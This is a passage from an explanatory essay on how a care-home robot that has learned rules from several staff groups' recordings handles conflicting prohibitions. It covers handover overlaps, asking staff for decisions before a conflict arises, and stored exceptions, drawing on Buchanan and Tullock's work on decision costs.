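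The method assumes that different types always behave differently and that their constraints explain the differences. Both assumptions matter for the care home. If two groups differ only in taste, the program may treat a preference as a prohibition. If two groups have different prohibitions but behave alike in the recordings, the program can't tell them apart.

#### When two groups are present

Sorting the recordings doesn't determine whose rules the robot should follow at a given moment. Each simulated robot in the experiments belongs to one type and obeys that type's constraint. The care-home robot belongs to none of the groups, so its designer has to supply a rule that links situations to groups, as with the day and night shifts in the example.

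Qiao and colleagues' model also lets only one agent act at a time, and they name joint constraints as a limitation. At handover, when the day staff and night staff are both in the corridor, the robot has two sets of constraints and no way to combine them. If the designer applies both, the robot must again obey the union of the two sets for as long as the groups overlap. Handovers might total an hour a day, about 4% of the time, but if breakfast falls within that hour, the robot could miss it every day.

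A group's presence may be the wrong test for whether its rules apply. The night staff's ban on knocking protects sleeping residents, so it should apply during an afternoon nap, when the night staff are at home. A designer who knows the reason for a rule can link it to the people it protects, but this also requires information that recordings may not contain.

Uncertainty about the context causes a similar problem. If the robot can't tell whether a resident has taken medication and cautiously obeys every group that might be relevant, it ends up obeying all of them again. It needs to set a threshold and follow a group's rules only when they are at least that likely to apply.

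### Asking a person

When the rules conflict, the robot could ask someone what to do. This helps only if it is allowed to wait for the answer. At the door, with all three groups' prohibitions in force, it violates group C's as soon as it stops to ask. Asking aloud might also wake people along the corridor, so it would need a silent way to send the question.

The robot can avoid this by asking earlier, while it is still in the kitchen, where it is allowed to wait. If the meal is due at 12:30, the trip takes three minutes and staff may need ten minutes to reply, the robot has to ask by 12:17. To know that it should ask, it has to foresee the conflict by running the infeasibility test before it sets off.

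It also matters who answers the robot's questions. Buchanan and Tullock point out that if the time and effort of making decisions were all that mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship, in which one person decides for everyone. A charge nurse can answer quickly, but she may also favour the customs of her own shift at the others' expense. Asking a representative of every group protects the groups better but takes longer. If each representative can refuse, each group has a veto again, although representatives, unlike recordings, can make a deal with one another.

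Groups can reach a deal more easily on a narrow question. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people gain less from hard bargaining when a large decision is broken into small ones. The night staff would lose little by letting the robot knock at room 12 at noon, but much more by giving up their rule against knocking.

Asking every time would soon become a burden, because with twelve residents and three meals a day the robot could ask 36 questions daily. Buchanan and Tullock observe that people save effort by adopting rules for everyday choices and reconsidering only when they want to depart from one. The robot can do the same by storing each answer as an exception for that door and hour, and asking again only when the situation changes.

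The designer still has to choose a default action for the robot to take if all three groups' prohibitions apply and nobody has replied by the time it must leave the kitchen. That choice may mean deciding in advance whose rule the robot will break or which resident will go without lunch.
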